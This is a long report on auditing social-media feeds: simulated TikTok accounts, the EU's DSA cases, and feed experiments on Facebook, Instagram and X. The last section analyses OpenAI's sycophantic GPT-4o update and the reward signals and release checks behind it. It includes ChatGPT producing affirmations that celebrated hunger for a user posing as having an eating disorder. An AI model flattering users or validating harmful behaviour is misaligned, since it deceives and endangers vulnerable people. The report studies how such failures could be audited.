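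Researchers can easily see when an account is banned, but it is harder to notice when an account stays open and some of its actions do not count. Mosnar and colleagues checked for this by requesting their simulated accounts' data under EU privacy law. TikTok's records of what the accounts watched were almost perfect, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary people who used only the website, while those made in the mobile app were recorded. The team had found that watching shapes the feed more than liking or following does, but this may be partly because the recommender never received the likes.

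Auditors can also check that the platform has learned the intended profile before they start measuring. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers gave 25 accounts a political leaning, then fetched about 60 recommended videos for each to see whether TikTok had picked it up. They didn't play the videos, because that would have changed the profile.

The hardest error to remove comes from simulated users behaving differently from real ones. Real teenagers have several interests, change their minds and leave the phone playing while they do something else. Researchers can instead ask real users to donate their viewing histories, but can't control what those users did. Tests with simulated users are therefore better for comparing accounts than for estimating what a typical teenager sees.

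### Advertising shown to minors

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller version of the proposed test, which an EU-funded team at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava ran in December 2025. Automated accounts may break TikTok's terms of service, but the researchers relied on a DSA provision that they read as permitting research into systemic risks.

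The researchers paired accounts for simulated users aged 16 or 17 with accounts for users aged 20 or 21, all apparently in Germany. The two accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest and ran at the same hours. For ten days, each account spent an hour a day on TikTok's website, watching, liking and saving every video on its topic and skipping the rest. The researchers left out a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its feeds drifted into AI-made satire and Pakistani politics, which the labelling software handled badly. TikTok showed the remaining six accounts 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were promotional.

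An AI model sorted the promotions by type and topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model on the type in about nine in ten cases. Some promotions were advertisements that TikTok sells and labels itself. The others came from creators and brands who did not pay TikTok to spread them and mostly had not labelled them as commercial.

The team measured profiling by taking the share of an account's promotions that matched its interest and subtracting the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. This baseline corrects the fault in the proposal by accounting for topics that are common in everyone's feed. The last three columns of the table show this measure for the promotions that TikTok did not sell.

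| Account | Ads sold by TikTok that matched | Other promotions that matched | Baseline | Profiling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 6% | 86 points |
| Beauty, age 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 (64%) | 4% | 60 points |
| Fitness, age 17 | none shown | 40 of 45 (89%) | 5% | 84 points |
| Fitness, age 20 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 (92%) | 25% | 67 points |
| Gaming, age 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0% | 93 points |
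| Gaming, age 21 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 (88%) | 1% | 87 points |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok obeys the ban for the advertisements it sells. The evidence is thin because the three minors saw only 28 of these advertisements. Three of the seven shown to the young gamer were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test, but the team rightly considers the numbers too small to rely on. One or two labelling mistakes could change the result.

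The result for other promotions is much firmer. The team ran only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it could not measure noise by comparing identical accounts, but noise is very unlikely to explain gaps of 60 to 93 points in all six comparisons. The ban does not cover these promotions, because the DSA counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it. An auditor who tested only what the ban covers would have missed 237 of the 265 promotions that the minors saw.

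The figures do not show that anyone aimed these promotions at children. The accounts engaged with every video on their topic, so TikTok showed them more, and a recommender may treat an unlabelled lipstick promotion like any other make-up video. The adult accounts' feeds also closely matched their topics. For a 16-year-old, the effect may be similar to targeting, which is why the researchers want the law to define advertising by its commercial purpose. KPMG, which TikTok hired as its auditor, had given no opinion on the platform's general duty to protect minors.

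### TikTok's false explanations

In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used simulated users to test TikTok's explanations of why it recommended videos. TikTok gave false explanations about comments on 34% of the videos it recommended to one account. Other explanations were too general to be useful, such as that a video was popular in the user's country.

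Simulated users are well suited to catching this error because the researchers had a full record of each account's actions, whereas a real person may not remember every comment. The mismatch proves that the explanation was false, though it does not show why TikTok recommended the video. The software that writes explanations may use different information from the software that ranks videos.

An auditor who relied on these explanations to understand how the feed works could conclude that comments were driving a third of one account's recommendations, even though that account had never commented. Auditors should first test a platform's explanations on accounts whose history they know. They may also need to save copies of the explanations, because the feature had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote about it.

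### Can users steer the feed?

To isolate the effect of one action, an auditor would ideally copy an account along with its history, then treat the two accounts differently. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, came close to this in TikTok's mobile app. They recorded the messages that the app sent to TikTok as an account watched videos, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. In a trial, four accounts cloned this way got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

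The team tested three topics, which were cooking, fitness and sports betting. After an account had searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it and then watched every video about it in its feed, the topic made up 38% to 44.5% of its next 200 recommendations. For accounts that skipped everything, the share was 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for each of the other topics.

The researchers then cloned a cooking account to test how a user could get rid of the topic. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked each one "Not interested", which was no higher than for an account with no history. The team repeated the comparison over 15 runs covering all three topics. The "Not interested" button reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten runs and about as much in the other five. The button works,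 but users have to find it by opening the share menu or holding a finger on the video.

In the last phase, some accounts that had been skipping a topic began to watch it again. In 11 of 15 runs, they soon got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. It was less common when accounts had marked videos "Not interested". Whether a relapse counts against TikTok depends on the user. Someone who has taken up cooking again wants the feed to respond, but someone trying to stop gambling may not, and it is hard to distinguish the two by what they watch.

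The audit by Ibrahim and colleagues was much larger and looked for political bias. Every week from April to November 2024 they opened 21 accounts, placed in New York, Texas and Georgia. Nine first watched up to 400 pro-Democratic videos, nine watched pro-Republican ones, and three neutral accounts went straight to the feed. Altogether the accounts watched about 394,000 videos.

Republican accounts got about 11.8% more recommendations that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side. The gap appeared in all three states, and differences in likes, views, comments, shares and followers did not explain it. This is good evidence of a skew, although the team could classify only the 23% of recommended videos that had English transcripts. It is weaker evidence of a bias built into the algorithm, because outsiders cannot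 see how long real users watch each video. If Republican videos held people's attention longer, a recommender with no built-in political bias could produce the same skew.

### The Commission's case against TikTok's design

The Commission has powers that outside researchers lack. According to the law firm Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. Two years later it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks of addictive design features, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised feed.

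The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists its evidence: TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to requests for information, published research, and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. The list does not mention simulated users. The Commission objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

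A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The European Commission issued more preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November 2026, on "rabbit holes". Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* objects that the more users interact with one kind of video, the more of it they get, even if it concerns sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but that the Commission found its analysis and safeguards inadequate. As of mid-November, none of these findings was final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply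 before the Commission decides whether it broke the law.

Outside tests support part of the November case. Kaplan and colleagues showed how quickly a topic can fill the feed, though they did not test videos about sadness. In *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, Loupia (2026) reports that users who press "Not interested" under a weight-loss video may still get more videos on the subject. This is compatible with the cloned accounts' results, because those accounts pressed the button on every cooking video they recognised, which few people would do.

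Researchers disagree about how far the feed leads users towards extremes. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, cites two Amnesty International studies in which the feed drew children who watched mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. But Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *ClipMind*, tested interests in war and mental health and found no evidence of rabbit holes of extreme content. The Commission objects to repetition, so its objection doesn't depend on settling this disagreement. A feed can repeat sad videos endlessly without any being extreme.

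Simulated users can show an auditor what TikTok recommends, such as a long run of sad videos or a skewed political feed, but not how those videos affect the people who watch them. Simulated users cannot become depressed, change their votes or lose sleep, and a script determines when they open the app. TikTok's usage data are better evidence of these effects because they record what real people did, but a teenager who scrolls at night may be sleepless for other reasons. Separating the effect of the feed from those other causes requires a randomised experiment on real users.

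## Experiments on the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X

### Why chance has to decide who gets which feed

People who see many angry political posts may well be angrier about politics than people who see few. The feed could have made them angry, or they could have been angry already and clicked on such posts, so the feed showed them more. An election campaign could also have both angered people and led to more angry posts. *Social influence and political mobilization*, a study of voting among Facebook users, describes the same difficulty in explaining why friends behave alike. Friends may influence each other, choose each other because they are similar, or share the same surroundings, and all three leave similar patterns in the data.

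In a randomised experiment, researchers assign feeds to users at random. If the groups are large, each will have about the same share of angry people, heavy users and every other sort of person, including sorts that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups that is too big to be luck must then come from the feed. The method can detect very small effects. In 2010, researchers randomised messages that encouraged 61 million Facebook users to vote, and matched 6 million of those users to public voter records. They estimated that the messages directly added about 60,000 voters, or one for every thousand users.

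The comparison gets harder when people leave the feed they were randomly assigned. Suppose the choice of feed has no effect on some opinion. Researchers assign 1,000 people to an algorithmic feed and 1,000 to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. In each group, 300 people hold the opinion. But 200 people in the algorithmic group switch the algorithm off because they dislike political quarrels, and only 20 of them hold the opinion. If the researchers drop these 200, 280 of the remaining 800 hold the opinion, or 35%, against 30% in the chronological group, and the researchers would report a five-point effect that does not exist.

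The remedy is to count everybody in the group that chance put them in, whatever they did afterwards. The difference between the two averages is the intention-to-treat effect (ITT):

ITT = average outcome of everyone assigned to feed A − average outcome of everyone assigned to feed B

In the example, the intention-to-treat effect is zero, which is correct. But it usually understates a feed's effect on the people who actually use it. If a feed moved its users' opinions by ten points, but only 80% of those assigned to it used it and nobody in the other group did, the intention-to-treat effect would be eight points.

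### The 2020 election study

The best-known experiments on feeds came from a partnership between Meta's researchers and 17 outside academics, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues reported the experiment on ranking in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, before and after the US presidential election, some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram got a chronological feed while others kept the usual algorithmic one. The team surveyed both groups and recorded their activity on the platforms.

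The team's own summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, shows that the participants were unusually keen users. Those who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average American user. For those on the chronological feed, the figure fell to 37%. What people saw changed a good deal too:

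| Change under the chronological feed | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | +15.2% | +4.8% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil content | −43% | no decrease |

These changes are relative to small starting shares. Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of the average Facebook feed, so a 68.8% rise brings their share to about 4.4%.

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their polarisation on issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% but also reduced participants' knowledge of the news. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*,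 reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures fixed in advance.

Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why. Three months may be too short, the platforms may have been around too long for a change of feed to matter, or people may get enough political information elsewhere. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues add that a ranking algorithm may also change what people write, which would affect both groups.

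Effects that spread from person to person can be larger than direct effects. In the 2010 voting experiment, researchers compared the friends of users who got the message with the friends of users who didn't, which required knowing who was friends with whom. They estimated that 280,000 people voted because a friend had received the message, more than four times the direct effect.

### Independence by permission

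Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's official observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, read drafts and governing documents, and conducted 41 interviews. In an interview published as *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he calls the research trustworthy but says it had "independence by permission" and should not be a model for later work with companies.

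The academics had negotiated a good deal of freedom. They took no money from Meta, their lead authors had the final say over the papers, and Meta could not suppress a result. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited these terms in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* when he claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" (Clegg, 2023). Wagner accepts most of this, and his main objection concerns what they were able to examine.

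Meta paid for the study, and the academics never held the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. The academics say the agreement let Meta reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Wagner recalls that some academics wanted to invent new kinds of feed and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta would not let them. The published experiments therefore tested removals and simple substitutes, such as a feed without reshares, and provide little evidence about what a better ranking formula might do.

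Access also depended on knowing what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One group of academics asked for network data, which shows who is connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, since another team on the project had some. Wagner can't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

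He is also cautious in judging the order of publication. Meta's researchers told him they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. This led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for America's divisions. But experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order.

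Clegg said the results added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond what the papers had found, and *Science* also objected. Few critics claim that social media is the only cause of polarisation, so evidence against that claim is a weak defence of Meta.

### A feed that changed during the study

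The second objection is that the control group, which was meant to use Facebook's ordinary algorithm, did not use it for much of the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the news feed during the experiment to slow the spread of false claims about election fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes in their paper.

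The public knows the details of only some of these "break-glass" measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. For one measure, Meta used software to estimate the probability that a post was hate speech or incitement, then cut the post's distribution by that percentage, so a 40% probability would mean a 40% cut. Others demoted publishers with low scores for news quality, or posts with keywords about voter fraud. Meta withdrew the keyword measure on 30 November and some others in early December, so the control feed probably changed more than once before the experiment ended.

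To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which means the chronological feed had 68.8% more. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24%, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78, and the gap would have been roughly 22%.

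That figure could be too high or too low. The measures covered only part of the study, and they may also have reduced untrustworthy content in the chronological feed. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of rumours after the election could have hidden some of the measures' effect. Still, readers who concluded from the original paper that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation got too favourable a picture of it.

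Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the research team had not discussed them widely. Guess and colleagues answered that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time. They said their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results, and that their overall conclusions stood. The editor of *Science* saw no need for a correction, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

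The reply is fair but incomplete. The randomisation was sound, and the lack of any effect on attitudes is a real finding about those two feeds in those three months. But if the normal feed does polarise people, an experiment that compares the chronological feed with a cleaner version of the normal one could miss it. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, unlike researchers, who register their plans in advance, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed for the study. They don't accuse Meta of having done so.

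### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X users can choose between the "For you" tab, which an algorithm ranks, and the "Following" tab, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Researchers can therefore run an experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to use one tab or the other. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation and approval from an ethics committee at the University of St. Gallen.

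The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the study in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% the chronological one. Participants were randomly assigned to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and earned $2.50 for keeping to it and returning for the final survey.

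This gave the team two experiments. The first compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with those who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compared people who switched the algorithm off with those who kept it. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for people who stayed on their old feed and the second for people who switched. The differences come from unrounded figures.

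| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities (average score) | 37.8% and 42.5% (+4.7 points) | 43.3% and 44.3% (+0.9) |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% and 25.2% (+5.5) | 23.4% and 22.4% (−1.0) |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% and 40.9% (+7.4) | 41.0% and 40.2% (−0.8) |
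| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% and 11.7% (+3.7) | 9.8% and 10.0% (+0.2) |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant and none in the last column is. "Republican priorities" here means treating issues such as inflation, immigration and crime as the most important. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. Views on issues shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test such subgroups reliably.

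To find out why the two switches had such different results, the team asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%) and fewer from news outlets (11.3% compared with 26.7%). After switching the algorithm on, people began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would also appear in their chronological feeds, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

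Suppose someone sees an activist's posts in the algorithmic feed, likes them and follows the account. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she will still see the activist's posts. An experiment that begins by turning the algorithm off will therefore find no change in her opinions, even if the algorithm did a great deal to form them.

The Meta study only switched the algorithm off, and its participants were established users who had already had time to collect friends, pages and groups with the algorithm's help. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched X's algorithm off for a group of 3,759 people, and a small sample is unlikely to explain that result. If they had run only that half of the experiment, they would probably have concluded, like the Meta team, that the algorithm had no political effect.

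The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the persistence is an inference from two different groups of people, who had chosen their original feeds themselves. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also differ in ways that no survey recorded. Facebook in 2020 also differed from X in 2023, and no one has tested switching Facebook's algorithm on for people who had been using the site without it.

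The estimates of the main effect are imprecise because they come from only about 1,200 people, those who started on the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for the Trump question runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice as large as reported. A combined index of all the questions on policy and current events gives a more precise estimate, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

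Compliance was also imperfect. In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and data from the extension confirmed this for 89% of those who ran it. The table shows intention-to-treat effects, so these lapses probably make the figures slightly too small. Participants also knew which feed they were on, which could have affected their answers, though it is hard to see why this would happen only when they switched in one direction.

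Gauthier and colleagues collected their data more than three years ago, a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. X has since rewritten its recommender and repeatedly changed its weights. The team could not tell whether X altered the algorithm during the seven-week experiment, the same weakness that Bagchi and colleagues found in the Meta study. Finding out how X's feed affects people in December 2026 would require running the experiment again. The formal audits of X under the DSA are more recent but did not measure effects on opinion.

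As with the Republican skew on TikTok, the result does not prove that the company built in a political bias. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggests that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, and that the most engaging political posts in this setting happened to be conservative.

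### Reordering the feed from the browser

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X offers, but a browser extension lets researchers build a third. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote such an extension for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in revised form in 2025. The extension intercepts posts on their way from X to the user's screen, sends them to the researchers' server and shows them in a new order about three seconds later.

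The server used a language model to look for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. The software treated a political post as polarising if it contained at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' normal feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it added more of these posts from other participants' feeds. Both experiments ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with normal feeds for three days and then altered feeds for seven.

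Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. Reported anger and sadness also shifted by 4 to 5 points while participants were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. Three quarters of the participants had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

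The effects are small, and the intervals around them nearly reach zero. One experiment removed 91% of the polarising posts that people would have seen and the other added only 23%, yet the effects were about the same size. With so few participants, the similarity could easily be chance, but it means a platform can't use the results to estimate how much it would gain from a given change. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and saw at least some politics there, and the researchers measured their feelings only up to the day after the experiment.

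In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell a little on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

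An average change of 1.5 degrees in feelings toward the other party is small. But the extension worked only in desktop browsers, so people who also used their phones still saw the usual feed there, and the new rankings could not change what other users posted. Both limits probably make the measured effect smaller than a platform could achieve by changing the feed for everyone. Many participants also dropped out, with more than 17,000 people installing the extension and 3,739 responding to the last survey, although the team found no sign that particular kinds of people had left.

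These results are compatible with the finding that X's own algorithm left affective polarisation unchanged, because Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that differed in many ways at once, while the extensions changed the supply of particular kinds of post. Extensions are good for testing what a feed could do differently, but less useful for establishing what the company's algorithm has already done to its users. They also can't change the feed in a platform's mobile app. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, presents the method as one possible answer to the problem that platforms rarely cooperate. It was co-written by Tucker, who led the academics in the Meta study.

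### What European law gives researchers

Bagchi and colleagues could check the Meta study only because Meta had earlier chosen to share data on news links, and Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022. Article 40 of the DSA is meant to give researchers a right to data, so that access no longer depends on a company's willingness to share. Under paragraph 12, researchers can ask a large platform directly for data that are already publicly accessible on it. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks in the EU.

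Paragraph 4 covers data that the public cannot see. According to *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which examines the request and then sends it to the platform. The regulator also decides whether the applicants qualify as "vetted researchers". Before applying, researchers have to consider whether public data would be enough, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, has an outsized role because TikTok and several other large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

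The rules address one of Wagner's complaints, that outsiders don't know what to ask for. Platforms should publish catalogues of the data they hold, taking account of new risks found in the yearly audits. The European Commission adds that a catalogue need not be complete, and that researchers may ask for unlisted data.

Article 40 gives researchers a right to data but does not oblige a company to change anybody's feed. To run an experiment, they still need the company's help, a setting like X's two tabs, or a browser extension. But they could request records earlier experiments lacked, such as who follows whom or which ranking changes were live on a given day. They would have to persuade a regulator that they needed the data to study a systemic risk.

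The first applicants found this difficult. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. Two of the team's members had already taken part in a pilot on data access. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers, said enough about its independence from commercial interests or shown that it could keep the data secure.

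On 19 May 2026 the European Commission and several national regulators met the platforms to help get the first data requests moving (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). By then researchers had filed almost 50 requests. A Commission official said the process was improving, but Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet received any data.

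## ChatGPT's flattering update and the call for outside audits of chatbots

Outsiders can see even less of what chatbots tell people than of what feeds show them. A researcher with a TikTok account can at least see what TikTok recommends to that account. A chatbot's answers depend on what one person has typed, sometimes over months, and normally only that person and the company can read those answers.

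In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The failure is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is brief, while *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) goes through the training and the checks before release. Both are the company's own version of events, and OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". They still contain enough detail to work out what an outside auditor could have found, and from which records.

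### What changed in training

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers test many small changes to the training separately, combine them in a single model and evaluate that model for launch. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The weights of these signals affect how the chatbot behaves, much as the weights in a ranking formula affect what appears in a feed.

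The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

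Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how such changes can still encourage flattery when combined. Suppose the old training scores a candid answer 0.30 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.12. The candid answer still scores 0.18 higher after one change and 0.06 higher after two. After all three, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher, and training starts to push the model towards it. Engineers who tested each change separately would not have seen the problem.

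An auditor would have needed the list of reward signals, their weights before and after the update, and test results for each change and for the combined model. These documents would have given the auditor good reason to ask whether the model would flatter people, because *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) had already shown that training on human approval can make a model sycophantic. The documents could not have proved that it would. To find out which change was responsible, somebody would have had to retrain the model without the suspected change, which takes white-box access and a lot of computing power.

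### The checks before release

OpenAI describes four kinds of check that are relevant to an update like this one. The last column of the table lists what an auditor would have needed to see to judge each one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update | Records an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good | The questions and the full answers, as well as the scores |
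| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model comes across in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off | The testers' notes, and who read them |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch | The pass marks, and the list of behaviours that could block a release |
| A/B test (a trial of the new version on a small number of users) | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it | A sample of the conversations behind the totals |

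The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it. If users reward flattery, a sycophantic model would be expected to do well on such a test. An auditor who read even a few hundred of the trial conversations would have had evidence that didn't depend on those ratings.

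The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time, and some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and its own favourable numbers. It launched the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". An auditor would have needed a record of that decision, including who made it, what the testers had written, and whether anybody had the authority to stop the release because of the testers' concerns. Interviews with the testers might have been more useful than the record.

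When OpenAI released the update, its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the process. The missing test would have been the easiest problem for an auditor to find. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing the Model Spec with the list of tests required before launch, without access to the model.

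The missing test would not have been hard to design either. Sharma and colleagues had asked chatbots to comment on the same text several times, with the user sometimes claiming to like it and sometimes to dislike it. If the praise rises and falls with the user's opinion, the model is flattering the user. Deciding how much flattery is too much would have been harder, and OpenAI would have had to set that limit before seeing the result.

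An audit like those under the EU's Digital Services Act might have missed these problems. In its audit under the act, EY judged Facebook largely by Facebook's own definitions and procedures. OpenAI says it ran the checks it thought it needed, so an auditor who asked only whether the company had followed its process could have given it a positive conclusion. OpenAI did use outside testers, but only for its most advanced models and risky new products, and this update was supposed to be routine.

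### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Once the update was public, anybody could test it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. This behaviour test took one message and black-box access. But OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it prominently, and its release notes gave little detail about what had changed. Outside testers had no particular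 reason to start work that weekend, and they could not have started earlier.

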